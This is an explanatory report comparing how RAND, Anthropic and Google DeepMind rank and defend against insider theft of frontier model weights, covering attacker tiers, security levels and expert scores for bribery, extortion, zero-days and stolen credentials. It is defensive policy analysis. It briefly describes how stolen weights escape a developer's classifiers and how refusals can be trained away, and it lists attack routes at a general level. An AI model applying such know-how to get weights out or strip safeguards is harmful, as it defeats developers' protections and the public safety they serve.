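# How frontier AI security frameworks rank and counter the theft of model weights by insiders

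## Model weights, the people who can reach them, and the three frameworks

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and that determine what it can do. The weights of the most capable language models, such as those behind Claude and Gemini, fill terabytes of storage. Developers usually keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model's answers, because anyone with a copy can run the model beyond the developer's reach. Protection against theft is now standard in AI companies' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies, eleven of which provide for such protection.

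Someone who steals model weights may break in over the internet or may already work for the company. These threats call for different defences, since a firewall will not stop an engineer whose job includes opening the file. Much of the vocabulary for assessing them comes from three documents: a report from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation; the ASL-3 Security Standard of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Both companies refer to RAND's scale of five security levels, so it is the natural basis for comparing their frameworks.

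### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on the weights because they embody the data, the research and the great deal of computing time that went into a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model far lower, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), or less than five dollars for about 750,000 words. A thief also needs the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but the structure of the weights may reveal it.

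Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Many of these act only on traffic that passes through the developer's servers. Anthropic described four such layers in October 2024, when it was planning its ASL-3 protections: access controls matched to the customer, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring that analyses conversations afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). None of these layers applies to a copy running in somebody else's data centre. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals with further training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the loss of both kinds of safeguard as the reason for securing the weights of dangerous models.

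Stolen weights are harder to contain than misuse of a hosted model. When someone coaxes forbidden instructions out of a hosted model, the queries leave a trail, and the developer can close the account, patch the weakness and watch for the next attempt. After a theft, the developer cannot recall the copy, and the thief can pass it on. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Misuse and theft can overlap, because an outsider can query a hosted model many thousands of times and train an imitation on the answers. RAND covers this kind of imitation even though the imitator never accesses the weights themselves.

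The value of stolen weights alone depends on what the thief wants to do with them. Google thinks a leaked model that can help with biological or chemical weapons could be highly damaging. For models that speed up AI research, it expects the gains to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which it sees as a reason against using the most costly protection for the weights alone.

Their size makes model weights easier to protect than an architecture, which an engineer can memorise and many colleagues need to know anyway. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and copying them takes time and bandwidth that a security team can monitor. RAND adds that most work with a model does not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can let staff use them through software that makes copying hard. This may limit the number of people who could steal the weights to a handful,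 even if hundreds work with the model.

### Four routes to the weights

An insider, broadly, is a person whose job gives them access to a developer's systems, premises or secrets. This includes employees and may include contractors, cloud technicians and a supplier's staff, though RAND, Anthropic and Google differ on who counts. Four hypothetical thefts from one company show how access and intent can combine.

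A rogue insider steals the weights without being asked to by anyone and without any outsider knowing of the plan. For example, an engineer who maintains the company's servers, and whose account can already read the weights, might lose a promotion and decide that his employer owes him money. He copies the weights to a machine he has rented under another name and starts looking for a buyer. He could equally have acted because he believed the model should belong to everyone.

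A recruited insider steals model weights for an outside party. For example, a foreign intelligence service may pressure a researcher by visiting her brother, who lives in its country, and then writing to her. She has the same kind of access to the weights as an insider acting alone, but the service can also give her money and advice on which alarms to avoid, and it can wait for a good opportunity. The term also covers people who take bribes, people who are deceived about whom they are helping, and people whom an outside party sent to apply for the job.

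A remote intruder can reach the weights without an employee's help. For example, a criminal group on another continent might notice that the company has not updated a file-sharing server with a known flaw, enter through it, and move from machine to machine for several weeks until it finds the weights.

Suppose the group finds the server patched and instead sends an engineer a convincing message that appears to come from the IT department. She types her password and approves the login on her phone, and the intruders then act under her name and with her permissions. Taking over a device can work as well as stealing a password. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

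This mixed case rules out any simple ranking of insiders against intruders. The culprit is a remote intruder and the engineer is a victim, but the theft looks like an insider's because the company's logs show her opening a file she was authorised to open. The log entries may be identical whether an engineer sold her password or lost it. RAND lists stolen credentials under one heading and bribery and extortion under another, yet notes that threats from insiders run across many of its headings. Any count of thefts "by insiders" would therefore depend on how such cases are classified.

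Defences also overlap, but only partly. Requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the weights obstructs the resentful engineer, the coerced researcher and the group with the stolen password. A background check on the engineer does not stop a stranger from later logging in as her. RAND acknowledges the overlap at its third security level, where measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as insiders or take over employees' devices. A company that strengthens its insider protections therefore also gets some protection against outsiders, which makes it hard to divide the expense between the two threats.

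### Who wrote the three documents, and whom they bind

Sella Nevo and four colleagues at RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* with Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, a security company. An interim version appeared in 2023, and RAND lightly revised the report in June 2024. The team interviewed 32 experts, including fourteen from frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, six government specialists in national security, and two specialists in insider threats. Judging by these numbers, the report draws much more on the industry it measures than on specialists in insider threats.

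The RAND report is non-binding and is meant to give developers, governments and outsiders a shared understanding of each level of security. For each level, RAND names the strength of attacker that a system should be able to thwart and gives a benchmark, which is an illustrative list of measures. It describes these benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND estimates what it would take to stop a given class of attacker but does not set conditions for when a level applies, so a developer or regulator must decide which attackers a particular model needs protection from.

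Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard comes from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dates from September 2023. Under the policy's second edition, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a matching set of safeguards. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy was worded at the time as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards.

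Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, describing version 3.0 as a "voluntary framework" in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem: if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer builds those recommendations around AI Safety Levels. The company says it will "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections, though the specifics may change. The protections still apply once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

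The latest version of Anthropic's policy is 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Anthropic had already amended the policy on April 2, April 29 and May 26. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) summarizes recent changes under headings for the thresholds on automated AI research and novel weapons, the dates that risk reports cover, redactions, and review. None of the headings concerns the protection of weights.

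Google DeepMind publishes the Frontier Safety Framework, though its text speaks for Google as a whole. The first version appeared in May 2024, and Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, as the latest. The framework's triggers are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), points at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. Google tests models for signs that they are approaching a CCL and sets an alert threshold slightly below it. When a model reaches that threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and plan a response. Each CCL has a recommended security level, and version 3.1 added Security Level 2+, which covers insider threats.

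Google's security levels are recommendations, so it may accept a model with less security than recommended if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it concludes that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google also adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not their benchmarks, so two developers could both claim to meet a given RAND level with quite different measures.

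Either company can rewrite its own policy, but the law adds some outside pressure. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents for requirements that go beyond its policy, so a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy need not become a legal duty. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that version 3.0 was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, is harsher. In a list of objections reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he calls the compliance framework weaker than the policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on models in internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has challenged parts of the list. If Calvin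 is right about internal use, the omission matters for insider theft, because an employee can copy a model that the company has never released.

### Three senses of "rank"

A ranking of insiders and remote intruders may reflect how likely each threat is, how hard it is to defend against, or which to address first. RAND, Anthropic and Google do not all use the same basis, and an attacker can rank high on one and low on another.

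The experts whom RAND consulted scored each method of attack from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation is to succeed. The scores don't account for the number of operations, so a high score doesn't establish that a method is more likely than others to lead to theft. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* attempts are independent of one another, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In an invented example, a remote attack works one time in twenty and an insider's attempt one time in two. If a company faces fifty remote attacks and one dishonest employee in the same period, its chance of losing the weights to a remote attack is about 92 percent, against 50 percent for the employee. Real attacks on the same defences are hardly independent, which would lower the 92 percent figure.

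RAND puts insiders and criminal hacking groups in the same attacker tier because they are similarly difficult to defend against. It explains that robust protection against either requires a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only partially. The shared tier does not imply that employees steal as often as criminals do, or that they succeed as often.

Priority is the order in which a developer builds its defences, and the order in RAND's scale doesn't match RAND's own assessment of the risks. The scale's second security level leaves insiders out of the threat model, yet RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer working up the scale one level at a time would defend against opportunistic outsiders before insiders, who are the larger danger.

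Google's levels also express priority, but Google also weighs the drawbacks of stronger security. The levels represent the minimum that Google thinks the whole field should apply. For models that greatly assist cyberattacks, it judges that stronger protection is probably not worth the harm to innovation, though it grants that well-resourced states might want such models. Anthropic's standard names the attackers the company undertakes to stop and those it does not, and since May 2025 it has excluded all sophisticated insiders. This exclusion limits what Anthropic promises and is not an estimate of how often such insiders try to steal weights or would succeed.

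## Where RAND's attacker tiers place insiders

RAND sorts attempts to steal weights into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, skill, time, money and access behind each attempt. Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers of that strength. Insiders first appear at OC3.

| Tier | People and skill | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
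|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | SL3 |
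| OC3: insider threats | Much less expertise than a syndicate | Not specified | Much less than a syndicate | Significant access to sensitive resources | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

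The table describes the upper end of each tier, so smaller or cheaper operations can belong to it too. The tiers classify operations rather than organisations. A capable hacker group that sends the same malicious email to a thousand companies is running an OC2 operation, but if it spends months on one AI developer, that operation is OC3. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND notes that a tier's title, such as "cybercrime syndicates", is only an example and that the full definition takes precedence.

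The higher security levels have more modest goals. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL4 system is meant to thwart only most of the relevant operations. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations, and in 2024 RAND thought that no developer could achieve this yet. Each level's benchmark includes all the controls from the levels below, so protection against insiders begins at SL3 and continues at SL4 and SL5.

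*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the tiers, reprinting both sets of definitions and applying them to the techniques and know-how behind AI models rather than to the weights.

### Why an insider counts as OC3

Outsiders in OC1, OC2 and OC3 all start with no access to the organisation. An insider already has access, and that access alone decides the tier. A researcher who has never broken into anything but decides to copy the weights he works with counts as OC3, even though he has less hacking skill than many hobbyists and has spent no money. If he tried the same theft a year after leaving the company, with the same skills but no working account, he would fit the description of an OC1 attacker.

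An insider needs "significant access to sensitive organization resources" to count as OC3, and RAND gives a senior member of the research team as an example. The definitions leave a small gap for insiders with less access. A receptionist with a badge and a company laptop may have no way to reach anything sensitive, so she doesn't meet OC3's description of an insider. She doesn't fit OC1 or OC2 either, because both describe people with no access to the organisation.

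OC3 also covers world-renowned criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. RAND acknowledges that this tier is more varied than any other, and that its members are grouped only because defending against them costs a similar amount. Because the defences against syndicates and insiders partly differ, the SL3 benchmark includes both sets.

Defending against both syndicates and insiders, as SL3 requires, costs more than defending against either alone, unless every measure serves both purposes. If, to use invented figures, each defence costs $10 million a year and $4 million of each sum pays for the same measures, SL3 costs 10 + 10 − 4 = $16 million. Comparable cost is a reason to give the two threats the same rank, but it doesn't explain why a developer worried about only one of them should pay to defend against both.

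RAND's summary of SL3 gives a better reason for treating syndicates and insiders together, which is that a developer at this level must assume attackers have unexpected access or capabilities. They may be insiders, know of software flaws that the vendor hasn't discovered, or have studied the system longer than the people who built it. In each case, a defence that relies on keeping strangers out of the network has already failed. The developer therefore has to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights and add a second, independent layer of security in case one fails. These precautions help against both syndicates and insiders, although they don't replace the measures specific to each.

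The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted a slightly higher standard, some wanted a slightly lower one, and others would have added or removed a few measures. RAND describes these as differences over details, whereas the disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were more fundamental.

### What a claim of SL2 leaves open

RAND considers insiders dangerous, but SL2 does not cover them because it is designed for OC2 attackers, who have no access to the organisation. A developer can therefore meet SL2 in full and still lose its weights to an engineer who copies them using her own account.

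Some SL2 measures would make her theft a little harder. The benchmark keeps weights on servers rather than laptops, logs all sensitive interactions and monitors copies of the weights across the company's network. She would probably leave a record, but it might only help the company identify her after she had taken the weights. SL2 also requires a hardware security key for sensitive actions. This stops a stranger who has only her password, but it would not stop her, because the key is hers. Rules that would prevent her from acting alone, such as requiring a colleague's approval, first appear at SL3.

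The omission concerns employees who steal on purpose. RAND points out that much of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm, and it covers their mistakes under other headings, such as exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. SL2 does address these mistakes, for example by training all employees in security, including how configuration errors can lead to breaches. An SL2 developer should therefore have some protection against an engineer falling for a fake email from the IT department, as long as the sender is no more capable than OC2.

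RAND's report also leaves measures against recruited insiders out of SL2 and places them at SL3, because its experts gave bribery and extortion the lowest feasibility score for OC1 and OC2 attackers. Yet its appendix says that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten to stab them, and describes a local criminal offering someone $1,000 for a favour, which is within an OC1 attacker's budget. The difference may arise because the scores take account of whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk. An amateur who threatens an employee risks prison for a file he may not know how to use. Still, the low scores don't show that only well-funded groups will approach a developer's staff.

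Anyone reading a developer's claim to meet SL2 therefore has reason to ask separately how many people can copy the weights and what stops them. SL2 sets no maximum number. It does include SL1's principle of least privilege, which gives employees only the access their work requires, but a great many employees at an AI developer could still need access to the weights.

In *Security*, a talk on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, the speaker estimates that most frontier developers are "just finishing SL2" and moving into SL3. The speaker makes clear that this is a personal estimate, and the talk is undated, so some developers may have moved on since. If the estimate was right at the time, most of them had built the defences that RAND recommends against opportunistic hackers but had not finished those against their own staff.

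A developer does not have to complete SL2 before working on protection against insiders. RAND generally recommends mature controls at one level before heavy spending on the next, because costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for organisations that must move up several levels within a few years, which may need to start early on the measures that take longest. A company that employs many people with access to valuable weights could reasonably take the same approach to insider protection, even if it has no plans to reach SL3 as a whole.

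For algorithmic know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a few measures against insiders at the second level, such as exit procedures for departing employees and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The formal insider-threat programme still comes at the third level. Starting earlier makes sense for know-how because an employee can pass on some valuable techniques in a short conversation. It also shows that a framework can use RAND's tiers and still address insiders below level three.

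### Several kinds of strength on one scale

RAND notes that attackers differ in funding, expertise, size of workforce, existing access to the organisation, and infrastructure. It simplifies these five factors "into a single scale", which it acknowledges has limitations. The scale is cumulative, so each tier has, by definition, all the capacities of the tiers below.

Two attackers are easy to rank when one has at least as much of everything as the other. Ten professionals with $1 million can do whatever one professional with $10,000 can do. A syndicate and an insider are harder to rank, because the syndicate has more money, skill and equipment but the insider has more access. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked like this is called a partial order. RAND needs an extra rule to put such pairs on a single scale, and it uses the cost of defence.

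Under the cumulative rule, if OC3 includes an insider's access, OC4 must include it too, although OC4's definition doesn't mention access to the target. The most plausible explanation is that a state can get an employee's help when it needs it. OC4 teams include specialists in human intelligence, which means recruiting and running people as sources. A developer aiming for SL4 should therefore assume that the hackers it faces may have a collaborator inside the company.

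RAND defines OC3's outside groups as starting with no access and its insiders as having far fewer resources than those groups. Someone who starts with both an employee's access and a syndicate's money fits neither definition.

A good argument for accepting these flaws is that companies and policymakers want to match each increase in a model's capabilities to an increase in security, which requires steps in a fixed order. RAND notes that organisations that define their own requirements can arrive at wildly different ideas of what robust security takes, and that this matters when a breach would harm the wider public. A framework with separate scales for access and resources would describe insiders more accurately, but every policy would then have to specify two levels for each model. RAND keeps the single scale and advises readers to choose the tier that "best fits" the operation they fear,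 then adapt their defences where the operation differs from the tier.

### Four engineers on the scale

Four hypothetical engineers at the same company have the same job and the same permission to read the weights. None is an especially skilled hacker. They differ only in who else, if anyone, is behind the theft.

The first engineer is disgruntled and acts alone. RAND explicitly lists disgruntled employees under OC3, so SL3 is the level meant to stop him. The only doubt is whether he fits RAND's assumption that insiders have much less expertise than a syndicate's professionals. The assumption is reasonable for most engineers, but one who ran the company's security monitoring might know its weaknesses better than any outsider, and RAND doesn't say whether he would still belong in OC3.

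An engineer who takes money from a criminal group also belongs in OC3, if one reads the definition closely. The group has no "preexisting" access, but the definition doesn't rule out buying access during the operation, and RAND's experts considered bribery quite feasible for attackers of this tier. It is less clear whether SL3 would stop the engineer and the group working together. The benchmark combines measures against syndicates with measures against insiders, but a defence that works against each may fail against both together. The engineer may know which alarm matters, for example, and the syndicate may know how to disable it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security so that one failure doesn't expose the weights, but the engineer might get past one layer while the group defeats the other. The developer has to judge how much security to add for this case.

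Suppose instead that a foreign intelligence service threatens an engineer's family until she agrees to help. She is an insider, but the service runs the operation and has resources far beyond those of OC3. The operation therefore fits OC4 or OC5, and SL3 is not designed to stop it. The choice between the two tiers depends on how much the state has committed, which the company can't observe.

A state's threat against an employee's family should not be ranked in a lower tier because it costs little to make. Sending two officers to visit her parents a few times might cost less than $10,000, the budget of an OC2 attacker. RAND explains that one more hacking operation costs a state little because it has already paid for the infrastructure. The same reasoning applies to coercion, since the state already has the officers and the power to imprison relatives.

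The engineer may not know who is recruiting him, because a recruiter can pose as anyone and invent a cause to suit the target. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI progress should be slower and receives a plan that supposedly achieves this. If the company catches her, it may mistakenly conclude that she acted from conviction, as an OC3 insider, when she was part of an OC4 operation. RAND says an adversary can also encourage disgruntled employees in this way, so the lone engineer could move up a tier after a single conversation, with no change in his access or skill.

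RAND's analysis of states mostly assumes a foreign government that steals in secret. None of the tiers fits well if an engineer's own government compels her to hand over the weights. RAND says only that companies in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets will find their weights much harder to protect.

The fourth engineer was working for a foreign state before he applied for the job. RAND calls this candidate placement and says it is slower and more expensive than recruiting an existing employee, but more reliable once it succeeds. Many employers look for similar qualifications, so a state can train agents years before it picks a target. One of RAND's examples is Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, who passed information to the Soviet Union. RAND's experts gave placement the lowest feasibility score for every tier up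 to OC3 and considered it feasible for OC4 and OC5.

The placement is less certain if a rival company sends him. Industrial espionage organisations belong to OC3, and each tier's score is for its most capable actor, so the experts evidently doubted that even professional industrial spies could get a candidate hired. A candidate who did get hired would be an insider with outside backing, much like the engineer paid by criminals, and the developer would again have to judge whether SL3 is enough.

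An agent planted by a state starts work with the same account and permissions as a disgruntled engineer, and the company may be unable to tell them apart. RAND assigns the agent's tier according to the resources needed to get him hired and support him afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise treat planted operatives as a level-four problem when discussing algorithmic know-how. They expect such people to remain difficult to detect even at that level, so they rely mainly on restricting each employee to a single area of research. A developer at SL3 that fears a planted candidate could follow RAND's advice to adapt its defences by adopting some of SL4's staff measures before installing that level's specialised hardware.

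## How RAND scores human and remote attack methods

A tier describes how strong an attacker is, but not how they would reach the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) list 38 attack vectors and, with help from experts, score each one for each tier. These scores are the closest RAND comes to comparing corrupting an employee with breaking in from outside. They also strongly influence the security level at which a defence first appears.

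### Thirty-eight methods in nine categories

For most attack vectors, RAND found evidence that someone had used the method successfully against a real system. It also included new methods that most of the experts who commented considered likely, and a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence. The list covers only steps that bring an attacker closer to the weights, so it omits other attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data.

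| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits flaws in software, including zero-days, which the vendor has not yet found or fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricks people out of passwords, cracks them, finds them exposed, or widens the access they give |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaks the encryption, code or secrets on which logins depend |
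| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Uses a misconfiguration, a less secure copy or a less secure way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, or reconstructs or imitates a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches machines that have no internet connection, picks up leaked signals, or taps communications |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Gets at premises or devices by stealth or force |
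| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromises equipment, code or vendors that the developer relies on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Obtains help or access from the developer's staff or from the company itself |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reuse RAND's categories for algorithmic know-how, explain that some group vectors by target, some by method and some by the access an attacker needs. Human intelligence is grouped by method, so an engineer who tampers with a server she isn't allowed to touch would fall under physical access, even though she is an insider. The five human vectors are therefore a poor measure of how many routes an employee could use.

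"Bribes and cooperation" covers people who help an outsider for money or some other reason, while extortion covers those who help under threat. Candidate placement means getting an agent hired. RAND's human intelligence cases include two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 on accusations of giving information to China, and a 2024 press report that Russia was forcing Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families.

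Organizational leverage and organizationally approved access involve the company as a whole. A government that controls a market the company depends on might use that control to demand access to the company's systems. Approved access requires no threat, because the company lets the attacker in, perhaps as a business partner. Neither vector fits the usual picture of a disloyal employee. An engineer who gives the partner what her managers agreed to share, for example, is following instructions.

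A recruiter can hide whom he works for, so an employee who would refuse to help a foreign intelligence service might help someone she believes is a journalist. A company therefore can't estimate its exposure from the number of employees who feel loyal to a hostile state.

Each of the five human vectors involves an outside party that wants the weights, so the scores include no separate estimate for an employee who steals them unprompted, such as an engineer who copies them after being passed over for promotion. That engineer might use some of the other vectors, with an advantage over outsiders, or might need none of them if his job already lets him read the file. The scores can still help compare recruitment with remote intrusion.

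RAND also covers careless employees outside the human category, under vectors such as social engineering, exposed credentials and misconfiguration. It cites reports that Toyota accidentally published a secret key on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. A frontier model's weights also take up terabytes, so their size does little to protect them from this kind of mistake.

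### How an opinion becomes a score

An expert judging how feasible a method such as bribery is for OC3 considers whichever attacker in the tier is best at it. OC3 contains both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, so its score for finding zero-days reflects the syndicates' skill, even if an employee can't write an exploit. A note to the scores refers instead to a "single arbitrary actor" from the tier, which would imply lower scores for a tier as mixed as OC3. However, Nevo and colleagues gave the experts a fuller definition that specifies the most capable actor.

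The target is an average technology company with SL1 protection, meaning widely available measures such as multifactor login and basic security training for new employees. If a vector consists of defeating a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the expert assumes the company has that defence.

An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Running code on a random office computer with no useful permissions doesn't count. Bribing an engineer who can copy the weights would count, and so would bribing a technician who can open one door on the way to them, so successful attacks can leave the attacker at very different distances from the weights.

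The expert then estimates the probability that a single operation will succeed. The weakness must exist at the target, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to accept the costs and risks. If each probability on the right assumes that the conditions before it hold, this can be written as:

P(success) = P(weakness exists) × P(attacker can exploit it) × P(attacker is willing)

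In an invented example, an amateur has a 90 percent chance of finding an employee who is vulnerable to threats, a 50 percent chance of frightening her into helping, and a 20 percent chance of being willing to try. His overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, or 9 percent. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The amateur's attack therefore scores 1, even though it would have a 45 percent chance of success if he tried it.

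RAND collected estimates from its interviewees, showed them provisional scores to correct, and held workshops where experts could discuss them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rounded summaries of opinion rather than calculated averages.

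RAND also set aside opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a group can't carry out an attack it has already carried out. This probably pushes the scores up a little, because one documented case is enough to refute a claim that a method is infeasible, while no single case can refute the opposite claim.

RAND also used the scores to help assign defences to security levels. A defence against an attack vector belongs at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. Finding an individual zero-day scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so defences against it should start at SL2. RAND used this rule as a guide and adjusted the benchmarks in consultation with experts, partly because defences interact and a company needs backups in case one fails.

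Under this rule, a method that gives an OC2 attacker a 15 percent chance of success adds no defence at SL2, even though ten independent attempts would have about an 80 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.80). The rule also ignores how far a score exceeds 1, so scores of 2 and 5 place the defence at the same level.

### Bribery, zero-days and stolen passwords

The scores below come from Nevo and colleagues, and the last column applies their rule. "Zero-days at scale" means having ready access to many unknown flaws, as opposed to finding one.

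| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Organizational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 |
| Finding individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
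| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |

All five human methods score 1 for OC1 and OC2, but even an amateur has a 40 to 60 percent chance of making progress through social engineering or exposed credentials. A company following the rule therefore protects itself against fake emails and leaked passwords from the start, but adds specific measures against bribery only two levels later.

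The score for bribery and extortion rises from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3, and no other vector rises by three points from one tier to the next. A plausible reason is that a criminal syndicate has people who can carry out a threat and is used to the legal risk. According to the scores, ten professional criminals would find bribing or extorting an employee about as feasible as finding an unknown flaw in the company's software, and considerably easier than acquiring zero-days at scale.

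Remote methods move slightly ahead of human ones at OC4, where the scores for individual zero-days and exposed credentials rise to 5 and bribery stays at 4. The scores for getting a candidate hired and for pressuring the whole company both rise from 1 for OC3 to 5 for OC5. Evading physical access controls is the only other vector on the list that rises as much between those tiers. A state's advantage over a criminal group is therefore especially large in getting its own people hired and in pressuring the company.

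Every vector in the table scores 5 at OC5. On the full list, human intelligence and running unauthorised code are the only two categories in which every vector scores 5 at that level. A developer facing a top-priority state operation can't assume that its staff will be a harder target than its software, or the reverse.

No human method scores higher in any tier than social engineering, exposed credentials or finding individual zero-days. This seems inconsistent with RAND's warning that insiders are among the biggest risks at SL2, but part of the explanation may be that the scores assume a target at SL1. Moving from SL1 to SL2 makes remote attacks harder but does little to stop an employee who has decided to help an attacker, so bribery becomes more attractive relative to the alternatives.

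The definition of success may also make remote methods look stronger than they are. An intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password may only get into the company's network, and still have to get through several machines to reach the weights. An engineer who can already read the weights may have only the last step left. Both count as successes, and the scores don't show how much work remains after each.

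### Why a score is not a likelihood of theft

Each score covers one operation, so the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. At the band midpoints, four independent attempts by OC2 attackers to find a zero-day would have a 76 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 70 percent for a single bribery attempt by an OC3 attacker. To rank the two methods, a developer would need to know how often each kind of attacker tries each method. RAND reports that experts disagreed even more about this frequency than about feasibility.

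It is especially hard to measure how often attackers approach employees in person. A company can count the fake emails that its filters catch, but an engineer who turns down a bribe may never mention it. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who relied only on detected operations would underestimate how common and feasible advanced methods are.

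How often attackers use each method also depends on the company's defences. RAND asked the experts to assume an attacker who would use a method "when necessary to steal model weights". Such an attacker may need bribery only after the company has fixed the known flaws in its software. A developer that saw no attempts to recruit its staff last year therefore can't assume there will be none next year, particularly if it has since strengthened its network.

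A developer also cannot multiply the scores along a sequence of attacks to get the chance of a complete theft, because the score for a later step, such as gaining wider permissions inside the network, already accounts for whether the attacker can perform the attacks that must come first. Multiplying it by the score for the initial break-in would count the difficulty of breaking in twice.

### How far the experts agreed

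RAND's experts gave fairly similar answers about ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords, but their answers on human intelligence, physical access and supply chains varied widely. The scores don't show this difference. A 4 for bribery could mean that most experts chose 4, or that some chose 3 and others 5, so it is less certain than the 4 for finding a zero-day in the same tier.

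Across all the attack vectors, the experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. The low scores for bribery by amateurs are therefore probably more reliable than the scores that separate an ordinary state operation from a top-priority one. Public evidence is also scarcest for the most capable states.

The small number of insider-threat specialists on RAND's panel could matter too, although its national security experts may also have known how states recruit insiders. Professional background can influence such judgements. Among the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later consulted, some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing, were necessary or worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. More specialists in recruitment might have changed RAND's scores for human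 methods, though it isn't clear in which direction.

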